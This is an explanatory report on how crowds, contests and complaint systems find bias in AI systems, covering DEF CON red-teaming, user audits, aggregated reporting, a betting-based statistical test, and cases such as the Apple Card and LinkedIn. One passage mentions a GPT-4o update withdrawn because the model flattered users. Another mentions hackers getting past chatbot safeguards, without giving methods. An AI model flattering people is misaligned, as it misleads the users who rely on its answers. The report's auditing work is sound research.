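Twitter presented the results at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and linked to the winners' code. In a post reprinted by Predictive Analytics World, the company said the findings confirmed that it could not solve these problems alone. Twitter had started to replace automatic cropping in May, before the contest opened, so the contest did not cause that change. The bounty is therefore only weak evidence that bounties get models repaired, though it is good evidence that outsiders can find more biases.

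### Public events and competitions

DEF CON hosted a much larger event in 2023. More than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers attacked chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI, according to Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. The participants got around the chatbots' safeguards and obtained instructions for illicit acts. These are security failures more than biases, as one would expect when a hacker conference invites people to attack a system. A crowd that large can try many approaches, but organisers who want to learn about bias have to set tasks about bias and invite people who would recognise it.

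The non-profit Humane Intelligence later used data from the event for the first of ten planned bounties. The bounty offered $10,000 in prizes for models that estimate whether a prompt will cause problems such as bias or misdirection in a language model's output. Such a model could help a developer decide which prompts to test first, but building one requires programming, even in the beginner category. Researchers have also proposed bounties in which entrants submit a correction and an algorithm merges it into the model.

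*Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) describes a university competition that stayed closer to ordinary users. Participants wrote prompts to draw biased outputs from generative AI tools. The researchers identified reproducible biases in eight categories and catalogued the strategies people used. Reproducibility matters because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one bad answer may be a fluke. But reproducing a bias does not show whether anyone would write that prompt outside a competition.

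### Faults that auditors overlook

An organiser can check what users miss by planting a fault and seeing whether anyone notices, since a count of what users found doesn't show this. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) did so in *All Eyes on the Ranker*. They held three workshops with 21 people, recruited on a university campus, who audited two ways of ranking Wikipedia articles. One ranker matched keywords, and the other used a neural network to match meaning.

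For the query "famous doctor", the neural ranker scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of relevance, while the keyword ranker scored 0.09. Participants noticed that the neural ranker's results were mostly men and mostly Europeans. The relevance score could not have revealed this, because it counts a famous doctor as relevant regardless of gender or origin.

The researchers then tampered with a biography of Helen Keaney, which normally ranked 17th in search results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Adding the words "Tylenol", "relevant" and "true" to its title and snippet lifted it into the top five. Although the screen showed only five results, participants at first accepted the list as genuine. They questioned the biography only after the facilitators prompted them several times to look more closely.

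Rezk and colleagues think that participants had come to trust the neural ranker during the earlier tasks. That is plausible, but every workshop did the tasks in the same order and nobody saw the tampered article in the keyword ranker, so tiredness or inexperience may also have played a part. Either way, people who had come to audit a search engine overlooked an odd result in a list of five, so an organiser can't take a lack of reports from users as evidence that a system has no problems.

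### Dividing the work between people and AI

People testing a system run out of ideas and miss details, so developers of auditing tools have begun to add AI assistants. Park and colleagues tested three assistants together with 71 students, most of whom had no experience of red teaming. The students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, including biased recommendations, false product claims and unsafe advice. One assistant suggested messages to send, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and the third drafted the report. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the assistants and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the assistants first.

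On average, 4.0% of a student's messages produced a failure without an AI assistant, compared with 14.2% with one. But 35 of the 71 students found no failures either way. Individual students also tried more kinds of attack with an assistant, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.5. The group as a whole had already tried every kind without AI, so the assistants added little to the range of attacks a large crowd would try. They would probably help more if an organiser had only five or ten auditors.

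The increase in success is hard to interpret because the students decided what counted as a success, and in the assisted condition they did so after seeing the AI's verdict. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same failure category as the AI in 96% of those. Yet only 51 exchanges counted as successful attacks. Students rated 133 exchanges as high or critical in severity, so at least 82 of those did not count as successes. Many students may have left the AI's labels in place.

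In sessions where the drafting assistant was available, the students also submitted 150 of their 160 reports without a single edit. The assisted reports had a median of 52 words, compared with 16 for the unassisted ones, but one student admitted to not spending much time thinking about them. This defeats the purpose of a user audit, because the developer wants to know why the output troubled that person, and an AI could have written the rest without them.

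The suggested messages were a better use of AI because students still had to choose what to send. Twenty-four students said the suggestions helped them think of attacks they might not have imagined, but six said the suggestions led them to imitate the AI's style. It makes sense to let people test unaided first, so that the organiser gets their own ideas, and to offer suggestions when they get stuck.

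AI can also help users by counting what a system produces. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for auditing image generators in which a model lists what each picture contains and charts the totals for a whole batch. A language model then suggests further things to check. In a test, 24 people with auditing experience explored more prompts, pictures and criteria with this guidance than without it. Automatic labels are imperfect, and one auditor the researchers interviewed put the accuracy of such tools at about 90%. Still, a count of 30 pictures with a few errors is usually better evidence than an impression formed from six.

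### What the counts mean

Organisers like to announce how many biases people found, but the numbers are not comparable, because each study counted and checked something different.

| Study | People | What they produced | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaries, DeVos and colleagues | 23 | 160 reports | 77 described both an algorithm's behaviour and a harm |
| WeAudit, Deng and colleagues | 45 | 164 reports | On average, about 80% of checkers understood the complaint |
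| Shopping chatbot, Park and colleagues | 71 | 558 test messages | The students judged 62 successful |

None of these checks measured how often the system was biased, and some of the reported patterns may be chance. Suppose an image generator draws men and women equally often and shows six pictures per prompt. About 3% of prompts will produce six people of the same gender by luck alone. The WeAudit students tried roughly 800 sets of prompts, so at that rate they would have seen about 25 such batches. People naturally report those and not the hundreds of unremarkable ones.

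A contest makes this selection stronger, because judges reward outputs that are striking. How much harm a bias does in use also depends on how often people run into it:

harmful outputs = number of requests × share of requests of this kind × probability that the output is harmful

If a prompt produced a slur 60% of the time but made up only one in 100,000 requests, it would cause about six harmful outputs in a million requests. If 5% of requests asked for a reference letter, and 2% of those letters described women as less capable than equally qualified men, the same million requests would produce 1,000 harmful letters. The slur would probably still win a contest to find bias, since a single letter looks unremarkable. It may also deserve a quick fix, because one severe harm can matter more than many mild ones, but the number of successful prompts doesn't show which problem is bigger.

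Organisers can reduce the distortion by changing what they reward and record. Twitter offered a separate prize for the most generalisable entry, which gave people a reason to look beyond a single shocking picture. Park and colleagues built a dashboard that shows developers the failed attempts beside the successful ones, so they can see, for example, that an attack worked in three of 40 tries. The four practitioners who tried it wanted more detail about how each failure happened, and one asked to replay a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked.

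## Collecting and combining reports after release

User audits and contests last from half an hour to a few weeks, but people can keep finding problems for as long as a system is in use. Some complain on social media, which occasionally gets a problem fixed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model about a week after users began posting examples of the model's flattery. That problem affected all sorts of users and made for entertaining posts. A bias against a small group may get less attention, because fewer users experience it and examples of it may not be entertaining.

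Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent channel for such problems. Aggregated individual reporting has three parts:

1. People report their own experiences with one particular system.
2. Someone analyses the reports together, over time, to find patterns in how the system behaves.
3. Some patterns lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version.

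Existing collections of AI failures usually lack at least one of these three parts. The AI Incident Database, for example, gathers mostly news stories, which can be about any AI system. One entry records that police in New Orleans used banned facial-recognition software. Adding up such entries doesn't show whom the software misidentifies or how often. Bug bounties focus on one system, but developers usually fix each reported problem separately and don't look for a pattern. Dai and colleagues knew of no public channel with all three parts for an AI system in mainstream use.

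### Who runs the channel and who can use it

Whoever runs the reporting channel decides which patterns are worth acting on, and their relation to the AI system determines what action they can take.

| Who runs it | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | Knows when the system changed, and can change it again | Can ignore the findings or keep them private |
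| An organisation that uses the system | A hospital collects doctors' comments on note-taking software | Can change how its staff use the system and put pressure on the supplier | Cannot repair the system itself |
| An outsider | A non-profit collects reports from a bank's loan applicants | Can use publicity or a lawsuit | Knows little beyond what the reports contain, and may run out of money |

The next decision is who may report. A report button inside a chatbot reaches its users, but not the partner of a user whom the chatbot has convinced that they are a "chosen one". A button in doctors' note-taking software would likewise miss the patients harmed by errors in the notes. A lender could reach people its software assesses by putting a reporting link in every refusal letter.

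What a report should contain depends on the analysis. An analyst needs only the reporter's characteristics, such as age and race, to find out whether a group is reporting unusually often. Those characteristics don't show what went wrong, so a useful form also has space for a description and, where possible, the conversation or decision itself. Some harms build up over weeks, and a form that covers only a single answer will miss them. But every extra question takes time to answer and may involve private information, so a long form will probably get fewer reports.

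The organisers could also publish summaries of the reports so far. A person who is unsure whether a refusal was unfair may come forward after learning that others had the same experience. But people may then report the problems already in the summaries and neglect others, as some students auditing an image generator did after viewing many worked examples.

### Vaccine side effects and bank complaints

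Two American reporting systems outside AI show how much the second and third parts matter. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by two federal health agencies, takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health workers. One report of an illness after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it. Officials therefore look for illnesses reported more often than expected after a particular vaccine and investigate them. They have found several side effects this way.

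The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also takes complaints from the public about banks and other financial companies. It passes each complaint to the company, which has to respond. This may help the person who complained, but if a bank treats one group worse than others, it can answer every complaint individually without anyone noticing the pattern. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from analysing the complaints together, although academics who did analyse them together found troubling trends.

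Even VAERS was slow to show who was most at risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors published accounts of patients who developed the condition in early 2021. Researchers later broke the VAERS reports down by age and sex and confirmed that young men were by far the most affected. The same delay could occur with a biased AI system if an analyst counts complaints without checking who made them.

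### Comparing a group's reports with its size

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a statistical test for this purpose. It starts from a simple comparison:

reporting ratio = group's share of reports ÷ group's share of the population

The population is everyone who could have been harmed, such as everyone who applied to a bank for a loan. If women over 60 make up 10% of applicants and 20% of the people who report an unfair refusal, their reporting ratio is 2. The test flags a group when there is strong evidence that its ratio exceeds a threshold, β.

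A high ratio might mean that the group suffers more harm, or only that its members complain more readily. The two can be separated algebraically. The reporting ratio equals the group's reports per person divided by the average number of reports per person, and reports per person equal harms per person times reports per harm. Therefore:

reporting ratio = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

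Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate in the whole population. Nobody knows the reports per harm exactly, but an analyst may be willing to assume that the group's figure is at most *b* times the average. It then follows that, if the ratio is at least β:

relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the relative risk is at least 1.4, which means the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than the population as a whole.

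"Reports per harm" counts every report, including mistaken ones. The value of *b* therefore has to account for differences between groups in how readily they report real harms and how often they report something that wasn't a harm.

An analyst can choose β by working backwards from the relative risk they want to act on. If that risk is 1.2, and the analyst thinks no group's reports per harm exceed 1.5 times the average, they should set β at 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. Rerunning the test on the same reports with a higher β is also statistically valid, so it makes sense to start low and see how high the threshold can go.

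Sometimes the absolute rate of harm matters more than the comparison. Let *t* be the reporting rate among harmed members of the group and *f* the rate among unharmed members, both as multiples of the average reporting rate in the population. As long as *t* is larger than *f*, a group flagged at β has:

rate of harm ≥ (β − f) ÷ (t − f)

If β is 1.5, *t* is 2 and *f* is 1, at least half of the group has been harmed. That is a large share to infer from a modest excess of reports, and the inference depends on *t* and *f*, which the analyst can't calculate from the reports.

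Both versions also require the group's share of the population. A bank may know its applicants' ages but not their race, and a non-profit may know neither. For the vaccine experiment described below, Dai and colleagues had no count of vaccinated people by age and sex together, so they multiplied the share in each age group by the share of each sex. This is accurate only if the sex ratio was the same in every age group.

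### Testing after every report

Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator will want to raise the alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this because it is designed to be run only once. If someone repeats it every day, chance will eventually produce a false alarm.

Dai and colleagues' preferred solution works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the group's share of reports is above the threshold. If *p* is the group's share of the population, each new report changes the gambler's money as follows:

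- If the report comes from the group, multiply the money by 1 + λ(1 − βp).
- If it comes from anyone else, multiply the money by 1 − λβp.

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. Suppose the group is 10% of the population, β is 2 and λ is 0.5. A report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, which is the threshold, the gambler breaks even on average:

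0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

So the gambler can't expect to make money at or below the threshold. In that case, by a theorem called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten, however many reports come in. The administrator can check after every report, flag the group if the money reaches $10, and still have at most a 10% chance of a false alarm.

That rule is for one group, and false alarms could become common if an administrator tested 29 groups this way. A Bonferroni correction limits this by dividing the permitted 10% by the number of groups. Each group then has to reach $290 instead of $10, and the chance of wrongly flagging any of them stays at or below 10%.

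This takes fewer extra reports than it might seem to, because the gambler's money grows by multiplication. If 40% of reports come from the group in the example, the gambler typically reaches $10 after about 32 reports and $290 after about 80. The full test does better by adjusting λ as it goes, raising the bet after a report from the group and lowering it after one from somebody else.

The test takes much longer for small groups, and splitting people into finer subgroups slows it further. A group that makes up 1% of the population and 4% of reports also has a reporting ratio of 4, but with the same fixed bet it would need about 900 reports to reach $290.

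### The test on vaccine and mortgage data

Dai and colleagues first applied the test to the actual sequence of VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after a COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups defined by age, sex or both, and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. With β = 3, it flagged them after 80 reports, on 5 April. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 later, after 241 reports at β = 2, partly because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May.

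This shows that a few dozen reports can be enough when one group is very heavily affected. It doesn't show how much time the test would have saved, because Dai and colleagues already knew which illness to look for. In 2021, someone would first have had to pick myocarditis out of all the other complaints, perhaps with the help of the doctors' published cases.

The second experiment is closer to AI bias. The Markup, a news organisation, had found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals in 2019, even among applicants in similar financial positions. Dai and colleagues used records from three of the largest lenders to test whether complaints could have revealed such a disparity. They defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy level of debt relative to income, and divided applicants into 115 groups by combination of race, sex and age.

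No applicant had reported anything, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, everybody who was refused a loan reported it, including people with too much debt. In the second, the chance of reporting a refusal rose with the applicant's financial health, and in the third it fell. The table gives the number of reports before the betting test flagged its first group, averaged over 100 random orderings.

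| β | Everyone refused reports | Healthier finances, more reports | Healthier finances, fewer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 519 | 638 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,073 | 1,542 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 2,714 | 4,157 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 9,977 | 16,425 (one trial never stopped) | 4,629 |

Raising the threshold β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test about 11 to 26 times slower, which is a strong practical reason to start low.

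When everyone who was refused a loan reported it and β was 1.2, the first group flagged had an average true relative risk of 1.65. A β of 1.2 guarantees a relative risk of at least 1.2 only if no group has more reports per harm than average. One group in this simulation had 2.3 times the average, so the guarantee did not apply, but the alarm still tended to flag groups that lenders had refused more often.

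The researchers also tried two simpler tests, which count a group's reports and flag the group when the count is far enough above the threshold. A cautious version needed 1,546 reports in the same setting. One sentence in the paper describes this version as faster than the betting test, but the paper's results show the opposite. An approximate version needed only 69 reports, but its guarantee against false alarms is weaker. When people with worse finances reported more and β was 1.6, the groups this version flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, hardly above normal.

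A flagged group is evidence of a disparity, but the lender might be able to justify it. For example, some applicants with healthy debt levels have poor credit histories. The simulation assumed that willingness to report depended only on a person's finances, but people may also differ in whether they know about the reporting channel, trust it or have time to use it.

### When people don't report

The test can miss a serious bias completely. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 people who deal with a system belong to a group that it harms twice as often as average, but members of the group report each harm half as often as average. The group would then file 10% of the reports, which matches its share of the people.

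| | Everyone | The group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| People harmed | 500 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Reports | 100 | 10 |
| Reports per harm | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The group makes up 10% of the population and 10% of the reports, so its reporting ratio is 1 and it looks normal. Collecting more reports will not change that. The assumption about *b* doesn't help, because it limits only how much a group over-reports. The absence of a flag is therefore not evidence of fair treatment, though a flag can be good evidence of harm.

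The homeless people who avoided hospitals because staff had mistreated them left few records in the county's housing data, and people with similar experiences may also avoid complaint forms.

Under-reporting is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the harms that went unreported. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) measured it for problems that residents report to city governments in New York and Chicago, such as damaged street trees. Several people often report the same tree. The first report establishes that the problem exists, and the speed at which further reports arrive indicates how readily people in that area report. The researchers found that reporting rates varied with a neighbourhood's socioeconomic characteristics, and concluded that a city relying only on reports will distribute its services inefficiently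 and inequitably. New York's parks department has used the estimates to adjust its work.

The method would suit an AI fault that many people can see, such as an offensive search suggestion, but would not work for a refused loan, which only one applicant knows about.

Even trained professionals rarely comment when they have a convenient way to do so. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a US hospital system where doctors could use AI software to write notes from their conversations with patients, and could comment on each note in the app. Over about 16 months, doctors left written comments on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93%. Of the 470 doctors, 55 left comments, and one of them wrote 151, almost a third of the total.

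The comments were still useful. They described wrong drug doses, invented diagnoses and statements attributed to the wrong person. Some concerned misspelled names and incorrect pronouns, which might point to bias if they affected some groups of patients more than others. But the researchers could not estimate how common any error was. Their software sorted the safety comments into topics, and 17% fell under sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented a lot, so this figure does not show that the AI was worse at sleep medicine. Notes that received no comments were not necessarily correct either, since many doctors may have fixed mistakes without reporting them.

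### Complaints about hiring tools in New York City

People can't complain about a system if they don't know it was used. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and the employer has notified candidates. On its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's consumer and worker protection department invites people to report employers who break these rules.

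The department relied on these complaints to enforce the law, and early on it had received none, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Some employers were probably breaking the law anyway. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

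DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Better complaint handling would not solve the main problem. The comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that applicants are often unaware that an AI tool has screened them. An employer who illegally fails to notify applicants also keeps them from learning that they have grounds to complain. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations.

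These complaints also concern missing audits and notices, so they would not by themselves show which applicants a tool treats unfairly. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits the law requires compare only race and gender. An employer could therefore comply fully without checking whether its tool disadvantages older or disabled applicants. A reporting channel for applicants could help fill that gap, but only if employers told every applicant, including those they rejected, about the tool and the channel.

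### False and coordinated reports

Anyone can submit a report, so people can try to manipulate the result. Review websites have a similar problem with "review bombing", in which many people post hostile reviews at once. Suppose a system has drawn 500 honest reports, 50 of them from a group that makes up 10% of the population. Only 63 false reports from people claiming to belong to the group would lift its share of all reports above 20%, the threshold for β = 2. It would take more false reports than that for the betting test to give a confident result, but a determined campaign could supply them.

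False reports can also hide a bias. If 40 of the first 100 reports come from the same group, 101 false reports from people outside it would bring the group's share below 20%. A company that wanted to avoid an alarm, or someone hostile to the group, could submit them.

Dai and colleagues' statistical test doesn't protect against coordinated reporting campaigns. It limits the chance of flagging a group that isn't over-represented among reports, but a group that sends a flood of reports is over-represented. The basic version of the test also assumes that reports arrive independently, which is untrue of a campaign.

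Coordinated reports can be honest. If a disability organisation tells its members about a reporting channel, many may describe real harms they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The group's reports per harm then go up, and the old value of *b* may no longer be safe. Discarding sudden bursts of reports would throw away this evidence. It is better to record when each report arrived and how the person heard about the channel, and to verify a random sample of reports from inside and outside the group.

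Paying people for correct reports gives them a reason to be accurate. But someone then has to decide which reports are correct, and people with subtle complaints may expect theirs to be rejected.

### Complaints that people post anyway

Some people who would never fill in a form describe their experience online. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 on 1,000 Reddit forums. A language model picked out about 575,000 that described harms from AI or worries about them, then grouped these into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without starting from an existing list. The computing cost about $3,500 in total, so repeating the analysis regularly would be cheap.

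The totals are rough. When the researchers checked 50 of the posts the model had picked out, about 30% were not about AI harm. They had accepted some wrongly included posts to miss as few harms as possible.

The category for bias, discrimination and unfairness contains 70,157 posts, about 12% of the total. A post could fall into more than one subcategory.

| Subcategory | Posts |
|---|---|
| How apps manage gig workers, such as delivery drivers | 34,023 |
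| Manipulative or biased recommendations | 24,925 |
| Discrimination between demographic groups | 5,546 |
| Automated hiring and evaluation | 5,380 |

Most of these posts do not describe a difference between groups. In one, a delivery driver accepted an order at 2.45 pm, was told to collect it by 2.43 pm, and was then marked down for being late. That is unfair, but it is a bias only if it happens more to some groups than to others. Only 1% of the posts are about demographic discrimination. This doesn't mean that such discrimination is rare, because a driver who gets an impossible deadline cannot see whether drivers of another race get better ones.

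Individual posts can still suggest what to test. One person with ADHD lost access to paid data-labelling work and suspected that software had mistaken their wandering gaze for cheating. They emailed an explanation, but the company did not restore their account. New York's compulsory audits of hiring tools would not detect a similar fault, because they don't cover disability.

To see what experts had overlooked, Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the AI Risk Repository, a list of 24 types of risk that researchers at MIT had drawn from existing literature. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of the 24 and partly covered eight. They also included several harms that the researchers did not find in MIT's list:

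- unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms
- the use of people's data to train AI without proper consent
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion

The difference on gig work is smaller than this suggests, because Rowe and colleagues match it to two broader entries in MIT's list, one on unequal performance across groups and one on inequality and worse jobs. The experts had identified the general problem, and the posts gave a specific place to look for it. People mostly wrote about what had happened to them, and the Reddit categories included nothing on environmental damage, the concentration of power or the welfare of AI systems.

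Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The researchers warn that older people, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities are probably under-represented, and they did not evaluate how well the model handled other languages. They also left out comments and posts of fewer than 50 words, so short replies to other people's complaints are missing.

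An analyst also can't apply the β test to posts like these, because most don't give the writer's age or race, and nobody knows how many members of each group used the system they describe. Reading Reddit is an easy way to find out what a reporting form should ask about, but it can't replace the form.

### Collecting data instead of complaints

Another approach is to ask volunteers for data about their ordinary dealings with a system, whether or not anything seemed wrong. Calacci, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, built a tool of this kind with an organisation of rideshare drivers. It gathers drivers' records to work out the take rate, the share of a passenger's fare that the company keeps:

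take rate = 1 − driver's pay ÷ passenger's fare

If a passenger pays $20 and the driver receives $13, the company's take rate is 35%. A driver can't tell from a handful of bad trips whether that rate is typical, but an average over thousands of trips can show it. The results influenced the wording of a state law on transparency, which is a more concrete outcome than most user audits have had.

Data like these avoid part of the problem with complaints, because they include trips where the driver noticed nothing unfair. If drivers also gave their race or gender, researchers could compare take rates between groups. The sample would still be volunteers, and drivers who already feel underpaid may be more likely to join.

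*RegretsReporter*, a browser extension from the non-profit Mozilla, was somewhere between the two approaches. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers used it to report YouTube videos that they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who didn't speak English were worst affected. Dai and colleagues (2026) count this as a success for combining reports, since it measured a disparity that many people had suspected. YouTube responded publicly, but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study.

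Outside projects like these often depend on grants and may not last. UberCheats, a browser extension once praised for helping workers check their pay, no longer exists. FairFare grew out of an earlier project, Driver's Seat, and it is unclear whether anyone ever used the data drivers had given Driver's Seat. An organiser who asks people for months of records should be able to tell them who will analyse the data and what will happen to it if the money runs out.

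## Checking whether a report shows bias

Most complaints about a system arrive one at a time or in small numbers, long before there are enough reports for a statistical test that could flag a group. Somebody then has to find out whether the system treats people differently and whether the difference is unfair.

### From a complaint to a test

Suppose a user complains that a chatbot writes weaker reference letters for women. A developer could check this in six steps:

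1. Restate the complaint as a claim that could turn out to be false. Here it might be: "Given the same facts about a candidate, the chatbot writes a less favourable letter if the candidate has a woman's name."
2. Try to reproduce what the user saw, with the same wording, settings and version of the system.
3. Vary one characteristic at a time. The tester writes pairs of requests that are identical except for the name. If the woman in a pair were a nurse and the man a surgeon, the job could explain any difference between the letters.
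4. Repeat the comparison on enough pairs, and fix the number in advance. A tester who stops as soon as the result looks striking will find bias too often.
5. Look for other explanations. A name can suggest age, class or ethnicity as well as gender, so the tester needs many names. The people who compare the letters shouldn't know which candidate was the woman, so the tester removes names and pronouns first.
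6. Decide whether a confirmed disparity is unfair. That depends on how much harm it does and whether anything about the task justifies it, which no number of pairs can settle.

If the second step fails, the third is still worth doing, because the chatbot may write slightly worse letters for women on average even if it never repeats the letter that upset the user.

### How many pairs are enough

Say the tester runs 20 pairs, and readers prefer the man's letter in 14 of them. If the chatbot had no bias, each pair would be like a coin toss. Twenty tosses can come out in 1,048,576 equally likely sequences, and 60,460 of these contain at least 14 heads. Just as many contain at least 14 tails. Those count too, because a preference for women would also have been a bias:

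probability = 2 × 60,460 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

An unbiased chatbot would therefore produce a result at least this lopsided about 12% of the time. The same proportion in a larger sample is much stronger evidence:

| Pairs | Man's letter preferred | Probability of a split this uneven without bias | Plausible range for the true share (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 (70%) | About 12% | 46% to 88% |
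| 200 | 140 (70%) | Less than one in ten million | 63% to 76% |

The calculation leaves out pairs in which readers had no preference, but the tester should still report how many there were. If readers had a preference in only 20 of 1,000 pairs, the name rarely matters. The pairs also have to be independent. Two hundred letters about the same two people would mostly measure how the chatbot responds to those two names.

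Small samples are even worse at ruling bias out. If readers would prefer the man's letter 60% of the time, a test of 20 pairs would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about 13% of the time, and a test of 200 pairs about 79% of the time. Very large samples can confirm differences too small to matter much to any one person, such as a split of 5,200 to 4,800, which is very unlikely to arise by chance but which few candidates would notice.

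### Why viral examples mislead

If 1,000 people each try 20 pairs on a chatbot with no bias, about 58 of them will find that it favours the man at least 14 times. If only those 58 post their results, readers will see 58 honest, independent reports of the same bias, even though the chatbot has none.

Viral examples are a selected sample. Testers can use them to decide what to test, but should measure bias only on newly collected cases. The pictures people shared of Twitter's image cropping made it look as if the tool almost always favored white faces, but Yee and colleagues later found that it did so 54% of the time.

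### The Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had got far better terms than his wife. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and set the limits, reviewed both women's files and within days raised their limits to match their husbands'. The bank might have done this because of the bad publicity even if it had not discriminated, so the increases were not necessarily an admission of bias.

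The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its staff read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. They also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch in August 2019 to the first complaints of discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or not.

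The department also asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained. In every case the bank cited lawful factors such as income, debt or missed payments. Many complainants believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same terms, but lenders assess each person's own credit history. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and the other had one.

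The investigation is good evidence against the claim that the bank gave women worse terms than men with the same credit record. Outsiders can't check the regression, because the department didn't publish the size of any remaining difference or the list of factors it held constant. It also didn't explain how its analysts knew each applicant's sex.

A regression like this can't show whether the credit record itself puts women at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank offers $10,000 to people with a mortgage in their name and $4,000 to everyone else. If 70% of men and 50% of women have such a mortgage, the average limit is $8,200 for men and $7,000 for women. The gap disappears when an analyst compares only people with the same mortgage status. Whether the gap is unfair depends on why fewer women have mortgages in their own names, and on how well a mortgage predicts repayment.

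The department accepted a version of this point. It wrote that credit data often reflect the country's history of racial and gender discrimination, so lawful scoring can perpetuate inequality. It called for stronger laws. It also cautioned that most complainants had good access to credit elsewhere, so their cases showed little about the difficulties of people without such access.

The department's criticism of the companies was about service and openness. Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal a credit limit, a rule the bank dropped after the publicity. Customer service couldn't explain the limits, and the law required an explanation only for refusals. The department thought the bank had been under pressure to launch by a set date and was unprepared for customers who would be surprised by its model's results. Better explanations might have prevented much of the dispute,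 because the bank had reasons for its decisions but hadn't told customers what they were.

### Changing gender on LinkedIn

Unlike the Apple Card investigators, who had the company's data, women who suspected LinkedIn of bias in 2025 had only their own accounts. Davis (2025) reports in *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?* that heavy users had complained for months that fewer people were seeing their posts. In November, some women changed the gender on their profiles to male to see what would happen, many under the hashtag #WearthePants.

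The accounts in the table come from Mathrubhumi's *LinkedIn algorithm favouring men*, Sifted's *Bro coding LinkedIn profiles*, Women's Agenda's *Women on LinkedIn see engagement spike after switching profiles to 'male'* and The Independent.

| Who | What she reported changing | What she reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jo Dalton, an investor | Pronouns | Reach up 244% |
| A user named Lardi | Gender | Impressions up 421% within days |
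| Megan Cornish, a social worker | Gender, and the wording of posts and profile | Views up 400% |
| A reporter for the news agency AFP | Gender | Thousands more impressions than the week before |
| Cass Cooper, a Black writer | Gender | Engagement down |

LinkedIn replied that its systems don't use age, race or gender to decide how visible a post is. Its head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, told The Washington Post that changing the gender on a profile has no effect on how posts appear in search or the feed (*Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men*). The company also said that posting had risen 15% in a year and comments 24%. More competition for readers could explain why many people's reach had fallen, but not why it would jump after someone changed the gender on their profile.

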